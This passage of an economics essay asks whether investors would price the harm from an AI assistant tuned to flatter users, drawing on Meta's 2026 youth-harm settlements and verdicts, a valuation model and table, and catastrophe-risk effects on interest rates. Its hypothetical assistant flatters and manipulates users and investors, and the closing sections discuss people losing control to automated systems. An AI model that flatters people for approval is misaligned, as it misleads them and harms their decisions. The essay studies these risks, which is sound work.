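These are raw changes, not abnormal returns, and other news affected several of them. On October 4, 2021, the S&P 500 fell 1.3% and all of Facebook's services went down for about six hours. So it is impossible to say how much of the fall in Facebook's stock that day was a reaction to Frances Haugen, the former employee who was the source of the documents.

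The fall in February 2022 was far larger than any of the others. Facebook's daily users had declined for the first time, by about one million out of 1.93 billion. Meta also expected privacy changes on Apple's phones to cost it about $10 billion that year. Investors marked the company down because it was likely to earn less, and none of this news meant that the service was doing users more harm.

### What the harm cost Meta

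The newspaper reports led to a joint investigation by several states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that 29 states sued in 2023 and accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states.

Juries reached the first verdicts in March 2026, in New Mexico on March 24 and in Los Angeles the next day. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). It concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). By June, awards from social media verdicts totaled about $375 million, or roughly two days of Meta's profit.

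The states' case could have cost Meta much more. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, reported on August 23 that damages could reach $1 trillion. Three days later, a little over a week into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*, and to limit how long children can use its apps each day.

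Meta's shares rose about 1% after it settled with the states. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) explains that the states had said they would seek as much as $1.4 trillion, and that the settlement left personalized feeds and ad targeting intact. If Meta pays the $17.1 billion in ten equal yearly installments, the payments are worth about $11 billion today at a discount rate of 9%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% rise adds $15 billion. Taken literally, those figures mean that investors had expected the case to cost about $26 billion, which a 2% chance of having to pay $1.3 trillion would be enough to explain. But the estimate is very rough, because a 1% move is well within the normal daily range for Meta's shares.

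Snap, whose users are mostly young, fell more than 8% on the same day, and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, fell about 1.4%. Meta owes about 30% of its payment, and has to apply the strictest limits on use, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept similar conditions. Investors had to consider that teenagers might spend less time on Snapchat, which would reduce its advertising sales almost immediately.

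Even if investors had known in September 2021 that Meta would agree to this settlement five years later, the correct drop in its stock price would have been too small to notice. The payments would have been worth about $7 billion at the time, or 0.7% of the company's value of roughly $1 trillion. This calculation uses hindsight and leaves out the remaining lawsuits by individuals, which could still be expensive. Investors in 2021 would also have had to consider the risk of a ruling that stopped Meta from personalizing its feeds.

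A separate privacy case shows that a maximum penalty is a poor guide to the likely cost. On September 25, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about how well it protected their data. The case mainly concerned a personality quiz that harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles for the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports that the jury counted more than 43 million violations and that the state sought $5,000 for each, or at least $215 billion.

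*Meta Misled New Mexico Consumers, Jury Finds, But Shares Hold Firm* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Meta's shares barely moved on the verdict. Investors evidently did not expect the court to award close to the maximum. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $580 per violation. That is still more than the settlement with 47 states and equals about five months of Meta's profit. Meta plans to appeal (Stan, 2026, *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*). The state filed its suit in 2021, so even this unusually large penalty took five years.

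### What a flattering assistant does to a company's value

Suppose an AI company tunes its assistant to users' approval and earns an extra $1 billion a year because more of them keep their subscriptions. In year T, researchers publish evidence of what the bad advice has cost users, and the extra profit ends. There is a 15% chance that courts trace the harm to this company and make it pay $40 billion that year. At a discount rate of 9%, the tuning changes the company's value today by

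G × (1 − 1.09^−T) / 0.09 − pL × 1.09^−T.

G is the extra yearly profit, p is the probability that the company has to pay, and L is the liability.

If the evidence takes 12 years to appear, the extra profit is worth $7.2 billion today and the expected liability $2.1 billion, so the share price should rise. If it takes three years, the extra profit is worth $2.5 billion and the expected liability $4.6 billion, so the price should fall. The table shows how the change in the company's value, in billions of dollars, depends on the delay and the probability.

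| Probability of paying | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +4.5 | +6.4 |
| 15% | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| 30% | −6.7 | −3.9 | −0.5 | +2.9 |
| 60% | −16.0 | −11.7 | −6.5 | −1.4 |

If the company has a 15% chance of paying, it breaks even at a delay of almost exactly five years. With a delay longer than about 18 years, the tuning is profitable even if the company is certain to pay. As in the deterrence condition for DuPont's incinerator, the victims' total losses do not affect these results.

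The calculation assumes that the extra profit ends after year T even if the company never pays, perhaps because users become warier of flattery. If a company that escaped liability could keep earning the extra $1 billion a year forever, the three-year case would change from a loss of $2.1 billion to a gain of $5.2 billion. Discounting the liability at a lower rate of 3% would shrink the gain in the twelve-year case from $5.0 billion to about $3 billion.

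The table also assumes that investors know about the harm. Those who don't will see only an extra $1 billion a year, and if they expect it to last forever, they will value the company at $11.1 billion more. The price should rise by less than half that much if the delay is twelve years, and it should fall if the delay is three years.

### Who could find the harm early

Outsiders can test a chatbot much more easily than a drug or a chemical. A researcher can describe the same weak restaurant plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and check whether the chatbot rates the plan more favorably when it is the user's own. In April 2025, users noticed within days that an update to ChatGPT had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

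This proxy failure lasted less than a week, which fits Hobson's argument. But it was easy to notice because the flattery was so crude. If a developer removes only the flattery that users complain about, the flattery they enjoy will remain. Outside evaluators could still find it, but their tests would show only that the chatbot flatters people. Investors would also need to know how much money users lost by believing the flattery and whether anyone could make the company pay.

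Business customers can measure the damage more easily. Suppose a bank gives an assistant to half of its financial advisers, chosen at random. Normally 10% of the bank's customers end up with an unsuitable product, and the assistant raises that to 12%. The bank would need about 3,800 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a large bank could manage in a few months. If the bank then canceled its contract, the developer would lose sales at once. If business customers like this bank provided $2 billion of the developer's yearly profit and half of them left, the developer would lose $1 billion a year, as much as it gained from flattery.

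Developers' employees might know even sooner, because they can see approval rising in training while other measures of quality fall. Haugen took Facebook's research to the press two years before most of the states sued. If an employee of an AI company did the same, short sellers could publicize the evidence and bet on a fall in the share price. However, most of the hidden problems that short sellers are known to have found were in company accounts.

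Investors already have some warning from lawsuits over chatbots. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported in June that more than 20 were pending against OpenAI alone. Florida had just become the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. The state wanted the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Character.AI, another chatbot company, had settled.

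Courts have also rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta had failed to get the states' suit dismissed under the same law, but it could have raised that defense again on appeal. A chatbot company has a weaker defense because its own product writes the harmful words. Investors should therefore expect a chatbot company to be more likely to pay, and to pay sooner, than a social network would have been. In the invented example, moving from a 15% chance of paying in 12 years to a 30% chance of paying in five years would lower the company's value by about $8.9 billion.

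But these suits mostly concern deaths and other severe injuries, which have an identifiable victim and often a written record of the conversation. Someone who made slightly worse decisions for ten years has no comparable claim. The suits could still help that person indirectly if a court forced a developer to hand over its internal research, as happened to DuPont.

### Why investors might still miss it

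Researchers outside the company would struggle to find anyone to compare the users with. Once most people rely on similar assistants, those who do not will differ from the rest in age, income and much else. Comparing users' finances before and after they began using a chatbot would not solve the problem, because house prices, wages and interest rates would have changed too. The bank can avoid this by choosing at random which advisers get the assistant, but nobody can do that for the whole population.

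The harm may also be too small for any one user to act on. If 200 million people share a loss of $40 billion, each loses $200. Most would never notice, and for those who did, a lawyer would cost more than they had lost. A class action could combine their claims, but the users would still have to prove that the chatbot's advice, and not their own judgment, caused the loss.

Competition could stop a company from fixing the problem even if its managers wanted to. Clarke (2020) argues in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that firms that give up a profitable proxy fall behind those that keep it, and that executives who benefit will lobby against regulation. In the invented example, a company that stopped flattering its users would give up $1 billion a year while its competitors continued to profit from flattery. Facebook's shares fell in 2018 when it made a similar choice. Users would also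 have little reason to leave one flattering chatbot for another, so the company would lose few customers when the harm became public.

Clarke also argues that people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because everything they measured would be improving. For example, New York's police tracked crime with a system called CompStat, whose results affected officers' pay and promotion. In one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was only about 40%. Investors in an AI company similarly see growth in users and subscriptions, but they have no one like those officers to ask. Rohin Shah, who largely agreed with Clarke, was less worried that AI would make such cheating harder to catch, because machine learning systems are easier to inspect than people. Easier inspection helps a developer's own engineers more than it helps investors, who rarely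 get to inspect the system.

Investors may also get their analysis from the same kind of assistant. Suppose a fund manager who owns shares in the company asks a chatbot whether they are still a good investment. A chatbot trained on approval will tend to say yes, because people like to hear that they chose well. If many investors rely on such answers, the harm that should lower the share price also makes them less likely to notice that harm. This is the most direct way the manipulative advisers Christiano describes could lead to an overpriced share.

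If the company is private, skeptics cannot short its shares. Venture capital funds can demand internal data before they invest, so they might learn about the harm earlier than the public. But once they own shares, they would want to sell them at a high price, and public criticism of the company would make that harder.

Investors seem less likely to react early when the harm is slow and falls on individual users. Business customers, evaluators and employees could expose the assistant's flattery, but investors would also need to expect it to cost the company a lot within the next few years. They are more likely to expect that when the assistant fails at work that a business pays for and measures. The Meta case suggests that evidence of harm, even from a company's own researchers, is not enough by itself to make investors expect such a cost.

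### Catastrophes that stop all payments

A $40 billion liability matters to investors only if courts and banks still exist to collect it. They might not exist after the much worse outcome described in the second part of Christiano's essay, in which automated systems fail one after another and people permanently lose control.

Suppose a trader is certain that an AI company will cause such a catastrophe in ten years. Shorting the shares will make money only if the trader can buy them back at a lower price and spend the profit. After the catastrophe there may be no exchange to trade on and nothing to buy. A put option has the same problem, because the seller could not pay. The trader can profit only if other investors become frightened while markets still work.

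An investor who plans to hold shares for a long time should still pay less for them if their payments might stop. If a company pays its shareholders CF a year and there is a chance q each year of a catastrophe that ends all payments, the company is worth

CF × (1 − q) / (r + q),

where r is the usual discount rate. The $80 billion company that pays $6.4 billion a year at a discount rate of 8% would be worth about $70 billion if q were 1%.

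But every other company with steady payments would also lose about 12% of its value, even those unconnected to AI. An event study would therefore find no loss relative to the market at the company that created the danger. Its shares could even outperform the rest if investors expected it to make large profits in the years when the catastrophe did not happen. Selling the shares would not protect an investor either, since bonds and bank deposits would stop paying at the same time.

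The remaining response is to spend the money sooner. If many people did that, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. In a standard economic model of saving, the interest rate after inflation is approximately

δ + θg + q.

Here δ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. With δ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. Adding a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe raises it to 5%. If AI instead raised growth to 10%, people would expect to be much richer later and would see little reason to save now, so the rate would rise to 11%.

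*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to infer what investors believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. It argues that interest rates would be high whether AGI was beneficial or disastrous, and that in the disastrous case the price of enjoyable goods might jump as people hurried to spend their wealth. It concludes from interest rates and asset prices in 2023 that investors thought AGI was unlikely by 2043. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also address the connection between AI and interest rates in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which cites their paper, is about how people might build up wealth in anticipation of such AI.

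There are good reasons to doubt interest rates as a forecast. The 2023 argument assumes that investors were looking twenty years ahead, but the evidence from births suggests they look only about five years out. Traders who disagree with the market also have little reason to correct it if they expect to profit only when others change their minds. Some people might save more rather than less because they fear AI will take their jobs, which would push rates down.

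High rates would be just as hard to interpret. They could mean that investors expected rapid growth, feared a catastrophe, or expected neither and were reacting to government debt or the cost of building data centers. A small risk would also be undetectable, because a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe should raise the interest rate by only 0.1 percentage points, even though it adds up to about a 3% chance within thirty years.

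A universal owner, such as a fund with shares in every company, has much more to lose than a trader can gain. If an AI company created a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the fund's portfolio would lose about 12% of its value. If shares in the AI company made up less than 12% of the portfolio, the fund would be better off stopping the project, even if that made those shares worthless.
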